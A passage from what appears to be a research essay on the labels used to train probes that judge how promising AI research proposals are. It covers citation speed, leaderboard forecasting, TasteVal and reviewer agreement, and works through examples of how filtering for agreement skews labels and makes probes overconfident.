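Zhong and colleagues tested the ideas that models propose, not the verdicts they give. To train a probe, researchers could label each proposal by whether somebody published a similar idea in the following year. The probe would estimate the chance that the field takes up the idea, which depends on fashion, funding and available equipment as well as merit. Such a probe would probably have given the bacterial theory of ulcers a low score in 1980, because almost nobody was working on it.

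Such cases may be exceptions. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human-written paper did worst. This suggests most ideas the field ignored were weak, but the reviewers could share the field's blind spots, and they were only predicting whether the ideas would succeed.

Citations measure interest in a paper after publication. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations, so that older papers don't rank higher just because they have had more time to collect them. Frontier models from late 2025 were poor at predicting this ranking when they chose between summaries of the papers. *TastyBench* also says that citations are probably a flawed measure of taste.

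Citation speed reflects how useful or interesting other researchers find a paper. It also rises when a famous group publishes the work or when many people write to refute it. The 38 papers each had at least 20 citations, so the ranking leaves out proposals that nobody carried out and papers that everyone ignored. A probe trained on this ranking would estimate how much attention a paper receives, but only among papers that had already received some.

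### Measured results

The results of some research ideas do not depend on anyone's opinion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their performance on a shared test. A model reads the goal and descriptions of two methods, but not their results, and predicts which one scored higher.

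After training on these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. With 869 test pairs, the standard error of the first figure is about 1.4 points, so the difference is far clearer than any between models on the 92 safety comparisons, even allowing for ideas that appear in several pairs. This shows that descriptions of methods contain information about their later results that a fairly small model can learn to use. Because the training changed the model's weights, the experiment does not show that a probe could find the same information in an unmodified model.

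This key covers the part of "promising" that is a forecast. It doesn't show whether the leaderboard measures anything important, what a method cost to develop, or whether either idea in a pair was worth pursuing. Leaderboards also include only methods that somebody completed and reported. If Mule and colleagues' model ranked one method for reducing deception above another, both might still fail on stronger models.

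*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured experimental judgement by how much computing a researcher needs. On eight open-ended problems in AI development, a language model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best expert attempt on each problem, meaning it needed about 43% as much experimental computing to reach the same score.

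Given these results, we can't safely infer poor research judgement from low agreement with researchers. Opus 5.5 was not among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, and the two benchmarks measure different abilities. A model could be excellent at finding out what works on a given problem and still fail to predict which of two proposals a safety researcher will like. Sherburn's test does not cover the choice of problem, which is a large part of whether a proposal is "promising". It also scores a whole series of decisions, so it provides no label for a single proposal.

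### What a probe would learn from each key

The table lists what a well-trained confidence probe would estimate with each key that can label proposals. The entries are inferences from how the researchers built the keys.

| Labels | What the probe's confidence would mean | Part of "promising" it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident safety researchers' preferences | The chance that such a researcher clearly prefers this proposal to another | Forecasts, weights and taste combined, for a small group | Whether the group is right, and proposals it finds about equal |
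| Reviewers' soundness scores | The chance that reviewers who agree would call the work sound | Whether the experiment can test the hypothesis | Importance, cost, novelty and the likely result |
| Papers from the following year | The chance that the field takes up a similar idea | What researchers choose to pursue | Good ideas that the field neglects |
| Citation speed | How quickly other researchers would cite the work | Usefulness and interest to others | Whether the work is correct, and work nobody published |
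| Leaderboard results | The chance that one method outscores another | The forecast | Whether the goal matters and whether either method is worth its cost |

These probabilities are not interchangeable. Suppose the honest-report method gets 0.8 from a probe trained on soundness scores and 0.3 from one trained on later results. Both values can be right, because a well-designed trial can test an idea that will probably fail. No survey or experiment could check the average of the two, 0.55.

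### How filtering removes the contested cases

Several of these datasets leave out close cases. Ho and colleagues dropped papers with middling scores or divided reviewers, and Baig and colleagues required strong confidence and a 2-point gap. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose results differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. These exclusions are reasonable, since a label that another reviewer would reverse is a poor basis for marking a model wrong. But people most want a probe's confidence when the case is close.

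To see the effect of requiring agreement, suppose that 90% of experts support 30 proposals, 50% support another 40, and 10% support the last 30. Five random experts vote on each proposal, and a dataset keeps those on which at least four agree.

| Support among all experts | Proposals | Chance of keeping each one | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 0.92 | 27.6 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.375 | 15 |
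| 10% | 30 | 0.92 | 27.6 |

The share of evenly contested proposals falls from 40% to about 21%. The 15 that remain now look settled because four or five experts happened to vote the same way on each. Their labels are effectively random, and another five experts would often reverse them.

A probe trained on clear cases can also become overconfident about contested ones. Suppose it reads a single number, which is 2 for proposals that 99% of experts support and −2 for those that 1% support. To output 0.99 and 0.01 on these, it needs a weight of about 2.3. If a proposal with 70% support has an activation of 1, the probe gives it

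sigmoid(2.3 × 1) = 0.91

The probe fits its training data perfectly, and neither its calibration on similar clear cases nor its AUROC would reveal the error.

The 92 safety comparisons are less one-sided than this, because Baig and colleagues did not require the other pair of researchers to agree. On 63 comparisons, most of the other pair's implied preferences supported the answer key, and on 16 most opposed it. On the rest, the preferences were evenly split or unclear. Fable 5 matched the key on 64% of the supported comparisons and 56% of the opposed ones. The opposed comparisons are too few to tell whether the model follows the confident researcher or the majority, since the 56% has a standard error of about 12 points.

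The unfiltered scores would be more useful for testing a confidence probe, because they would let us check whether the probe's score moves towards 0.5 as people become more divided, as with the contentious moral cases. Four researchers per proposal is too few, since a proposal that divides the field equally would still get a unanimous vote one time in eight. With 20 researchers, the standard error of the measured support for such a proposal would be about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an even split from near-agreement, but not 60% support from 70%.
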